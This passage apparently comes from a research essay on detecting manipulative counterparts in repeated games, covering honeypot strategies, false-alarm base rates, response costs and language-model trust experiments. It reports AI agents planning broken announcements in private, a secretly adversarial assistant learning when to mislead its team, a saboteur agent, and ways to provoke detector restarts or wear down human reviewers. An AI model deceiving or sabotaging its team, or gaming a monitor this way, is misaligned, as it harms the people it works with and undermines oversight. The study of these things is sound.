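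*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that many standard learning rules do not account for changes in the other player, so such drift is likely to be common. To remedy it, Donahue and colleagues have the leader start learning only after the follower has partly converged. Both players' losses then grow no faster than about T^(2/3) in a game of T rounds, and no pair of algorithms can guarantee a lower order of growth. A follower could also ignore its early rewards, which would remove the effect of an early honeypot. But a leader who knew when the follower would stop ignoring rewards could start the honeypot then.

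### Telling drift from design

The timing of a change in the counterpart's play is some evidence of intent. The leader in Kocabay and colleagues' model switches once the follower's index for the target action is high enough, so it should switch sooner against followers that settle sooner. A designer who runs many copies of a learner could make some settle later and check whether the counterpart also switches later against those copies. Such a pattern wouldn't be conclusive, because an honest counterpart that is learning also gets payoffs that depend on the follower's actions, so its play may respond to the follower too.

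Repeated changes are stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose only 5% of rounds fall shortly after the follower has settled on an action. If the counterpart's changes were unrelated to the follower's choices, the chance that three separate changes would all fall in those rounds would be about 1 in 8,000.

A monitor that knows the counterpart's payoffs can also measure how much the counterpart gave up. Playing Top for 1,000 rounds earns the leader nothing, which is reasonable the first time if it is still exploring, but much less so once it has seen Bottom yield 1. A leader using UCB1 would, by calculation, return to Top only about 24 times in 200,000 rounds if Bottom kept yielding 1. A second long honeypot is therefore hard to explain as learning, though it could still be innocent. A shop that offers lapsed customers another introductory discount also gives up income to influence their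 later choices, and most people wouldn't call that deception.

If the counterpart is a language model, a monitor may be able to read its plans. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents played ten rounds of several games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted. In the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of these deviations already appeared in their private plans. The plans are direct evidence that the deviations were deliberate, which rewards can't provide. However, Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

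### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when few counterparts manipulate. Let π be the share of counterparts who manipulate, d the probability that the test detects one of them, and f the probability that it raises an alarm for an honest one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{manipulation}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

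Suppose a company's learners deal with 1,000 counterparts, of whom 10 manipulate. The test detects 90% of the manipulators and falsely flags 5% of the others. It raises about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms are correct.

That 5% applies to counterparts whose play is steady. Now suppose that 190 of the 990 honest counterparts are still learning, and that half of them change their play enough to set off the test, adding 95 alarms. The 800 steady counterparts set off another 40, so only 9 of the 144 alarms, or about 6%, are for manipulators. Even if a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate for steady counterparts to 0.1% without missing any more manipulators, only about 9% of alarms would be correct. The 95 alarms from learning counterparts would remain, because the learner's rewards from them really did change.

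Computer security has long had the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm for only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. At 1 in 1,000, about 98% are false, and Axelsson expects that people would stop paying attention to them. Detectors of AI-generated images are a more recent example. If 1% of images are synthetic, only 13% of the alerts from the combined detector in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) would be correct, compared with 57% for one of its components, because the combined detector's false-positive rate is about nine times as high.

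The share of counterparts who manipulate bandit learners is unknown, so nobody can say what fraction of the counterparts a platform excludes are honest. That fraction rises as the threat of exclusion deters more cheating. If almost nobody cheats, almost all the counterparts still excluded will be honest ones flagged by chance.

### What each response costs

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the learner does next. Suppose a leader plays Top and Bottom with equal probability throughout a 200,000-round game, so that Left pays 0.45 more than Right on average. The follower uses the original UCB1 and gets a false alarm halfway through. These are estimates of its losses over the remaining 100,000 rounds:

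| Response | Follower's loss if the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Restart UCB1 | about 44 |
| Switch permanently to EXP3 | at most about 980, in expectation |
| Never play Left again | about 45,000 |
| Keep playing while a person checks | the cost of the check |

A restart does little harm because the follower soon relearns that Left is better. It is also appropriate when the counterpart is still learning, since the old rewards are out of date whatever caused the change. The decision to restart therefore relies only on the rewards having changed, which is what the alarm shows.

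EXP3's figure is an upper bound, so the real loss may be much smaller. But EXP3 does not fully protect the learner. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker who alters rewards can make any no-regret bandit algorithm choose a target action in nearly every round, while keeping the total change small relative to the number of rounds. A milder option is to keep the history and explore more. In the altered-reward experiments of *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a method that enlarged its exploration bonus and never restarted performed very well.

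Exclusion is the only response in the table that treats the counterpart as guilty. In this game, an honest leader who is excluded also loses about 50,000 points, its entire income for the second half. In the first version of the invented example, there were 5.5 false alarms for every correct one. If counterparts were excluded after a single alarm, their followers would lose about 250,000 points for each manipulator caught, compared with about 240 for restarts. Exclusion is hard to justify on that evidence unless manipulation is extremely damaging.

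Waiting for more evidence reduces these costs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. In the first invented example, a second alarm based on new rewards would raise the probability of manipulation from 15% to 77% if false alarms were independent. They wouldn't be independent if the counterpart were still learning, because it could easily set off the test twice.

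A person can check an alarm against evidence outside the reward history, such as a change in the counterpart's costs or a message explaining a new price. With 144 alarms and 9 detected manipulators, this takes 16 checks for each manipulator found. The delay may not matter much. In the honeypot game's trap, the follower loses 0.10 points per round compared with its best reply, so it loses 100 points during a check that takes 1,000 rounds. When one counterpart matters enough to justify the work, the most sensible approach seems to be to restart while a person checks the alarm, and to exclude the counterpart only after that check.

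### Whether a leader can provoke restarts

A leader controls the follower's rewards, so it can deliberately set off an alarm by changing them. Kocabay and colleagues didn't test this, but a calculation for their two-by-two game suggests that doing so can benefit the leader. The calculation assumes that the follower has the low exploration constant of 0.2 from their paper and uses the likelihood-ratio test for noise of σ = 0.5, with a 2.5% false-alarm probability for each action.

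After a restart, the follower tries Left and Right once each. The leader plays Top in both rounds, so Left gives a reward of 1 and Right gives 0. The leader then plays Bottom, and the follower stays on Left for about 300 rounds. Just before the follower would switch to Right, the leader returns to Top. The sudden rise in Left's reward sets off the alarm after about 25 rounds, and the follower forgets everything it has learned.

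Each cycle takes about 330 rounds and earns the leader about 3 points more than the Stackelberg value. Over 200,000 rounds this comes to nearly 2,000 points. Without the restarts, the leader could use the same trick only once, for a gain of roughly 26 points. The test therefore lets the leader keep gaining, though at 0.01 points per round the gain is still minor.

The designer could prevent this particular cycle by ignoring rises in the reward of an action the follower is already playing, since such rises give the follower no reason to switch actions. More exploration would also help.

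A counterpart could also set off alarms to wear down the people who check them. Axelsson mentions the burglars' wisdom that electronic alarms are best defeated in the daytime, when false alarms have made the staff careless.

### Whether the follower lost anything

In the published honeypot run, whether the follower was harmed depends on what it would otherwise have received. The table covers the undefended follower whose leader returns to the Stackelberg mixture after the escape. All figures are calculated and approximate.

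| Compared with | Honeypot | Trap | Rest of the game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who always plays the Stackelberg mixture | +500 | −176 | 0 | +324 |
| A leader who always plays Top 11% of the time | +489 | −213 | −2,030 | −1,750 |
| The follower's own best reply in each round | −1 | −353 | 0 | −354 |

The follower did slightly better under the manipulation than it would have under the Stackelberg mixture, because it gained more in the honeypot than it lost in the trap. About 53,800 of the leader's 55,179-point gain came after the escape, without making the follower worse off.

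The second row leads to the opposite conclusion. Playing Top slightly more often gives the follower an extra 0.0105 per round, which adds up over nearly 200,000 rounds. The leaders in the first two rows are both honest, so "worse off than under honest play" is not a precise standard unless we specify which honest play we mean.

The last row shows whether the follower could have done better against the moves the leader actually made. This comparison matters most to a designer who wants to improve the learner, because it doesn't require guessing what another leader would have done. It is less suitable for deciding compensation, because a follower that always gave its best reply would have left during the trap, and a leader who expected that would have had no reason to offer the honeypot.

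If the leader never leaves the trap, the follower gets about 0.55 per round from Right after the escape and finishes the game with about 10,000 points more than the Stackelberg mixture would have given it. An alarm would correctly signal the change in play, but the follower would have suffered little harm.

An alarm is most likely to mean real harm in a zero-sum game, such as the matching game, because every point the leader gains by manipulation is one the follower loses.

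### Manipulation that helps the learner

Manipulation can improve what the learner learns. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) gives an example with the roles reversed. The leader must estimate a number that only the follower knows, using noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower can distort those actions, within a budget, to steer the estimate.

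In the example, the true number is 1 or −1. The leader's learning rule is biased towards zero, so when the true number is 1, the leader's average estimate is about 0.46. The follower wants the leader to believe the number is 3. With a small budget, the follower raises the average estimate to about 0.48, which is closer to the true number.

Güçlü and colleagues measure the leader's loss per round against what it could achieve if it knew the number and could choose both players' actions. Their formula gives a loss of 0.1461 with no manipulation and 0.1457 with a manipulation budget of 0.0003 per round. With a budget of 0.01, the loss rises to 0.1546 because the distorted actions also hurt the leader directly.

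The example proves that manipulation isn't always harmful, but the largest calculated saving is only about 0.3%, and it disappears once the budget passes about 0.0012. The saving also exists only because the leader uses a poor learning rule, and correcting the rule's bias would be better than relying on a manipulator. In a version of the game where the follower's actions harm the leader more, manipulation hurts the leader from the start.

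### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can detect untrustworthy counterparts. The experiment most like a honeypot is *Learning to Lie* (2025), in which a team decides how much influence to give each member, including an AI assistant that is secretly working against it. The assistant learns how its teammates' trust changes and uses this to decide when to mislead them. The attacks lowered the scores of human teams. They also hurt the performance of language models that received the same histories of right and wrong answers and allocated the influence themselves. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were the most vulnerable, although DeepSeek-R1 still did better overall than the humans and the other models. Because the language models saw replayed histories, the assistant couldn't adapt to them, so a live attack might do more damage.

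Some models also settle on an option very quickly, which makes them good targets for a lure. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four models choose 100 times between two options that gave rewards equally often. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored briefly, then mostly stayed with one option once it had rewarded them. Newer models may behave differently. The study's adversary has to make a reward available exactly 25 times for each option, so a monitor that only counted available rewards could not detect the adversary.

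*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) measures detection directly. Five language-model agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents updated a trust score for each of the others. In the main setting, which included two honest hard bargainers, agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation.

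That is impressive, but it's an easier task than detecting a honeypot because the saboteur obstructs from the start, without first building trust. Every group also has exactly one saboteur, so the experiment can't measure how often agents would suspect somebody in a group where everyone was honest.

Even so, some of the suspicion fell on the wrong agents. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and a fixed scoring rubric, only 27% to 30% of the votes on distrusted agents' proposals were on the saboteur's. Most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers, whose refusals can look like sabotage. The saboteur's share was 69% to 100% for the other combinations of the two main models and scoring methods.

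Accurate trust scores also did little good without instructions on how to use them. No group given only the scores reached significantly more agreements than agents without scores. When Sarker and colleagues gave agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast the same scores with instructions, the agreement rate in the setting with only one hard bargainer rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method.

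Broken announcements are also a poor guide to harm. In Shi and colleagues' version of the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill, which tempts each of them to order the expensive meal. Agents running on Llama-4-Maverick broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, and those running on GPT-5.2 broke theirs 96.7% of the time. But the Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. They earned 2.99 on average, while the GPT-5.2 agents, who kept ordering the expensive meal, earned 2.00. A monitor that punished every broken announcement would have treated the two groups almost identically.
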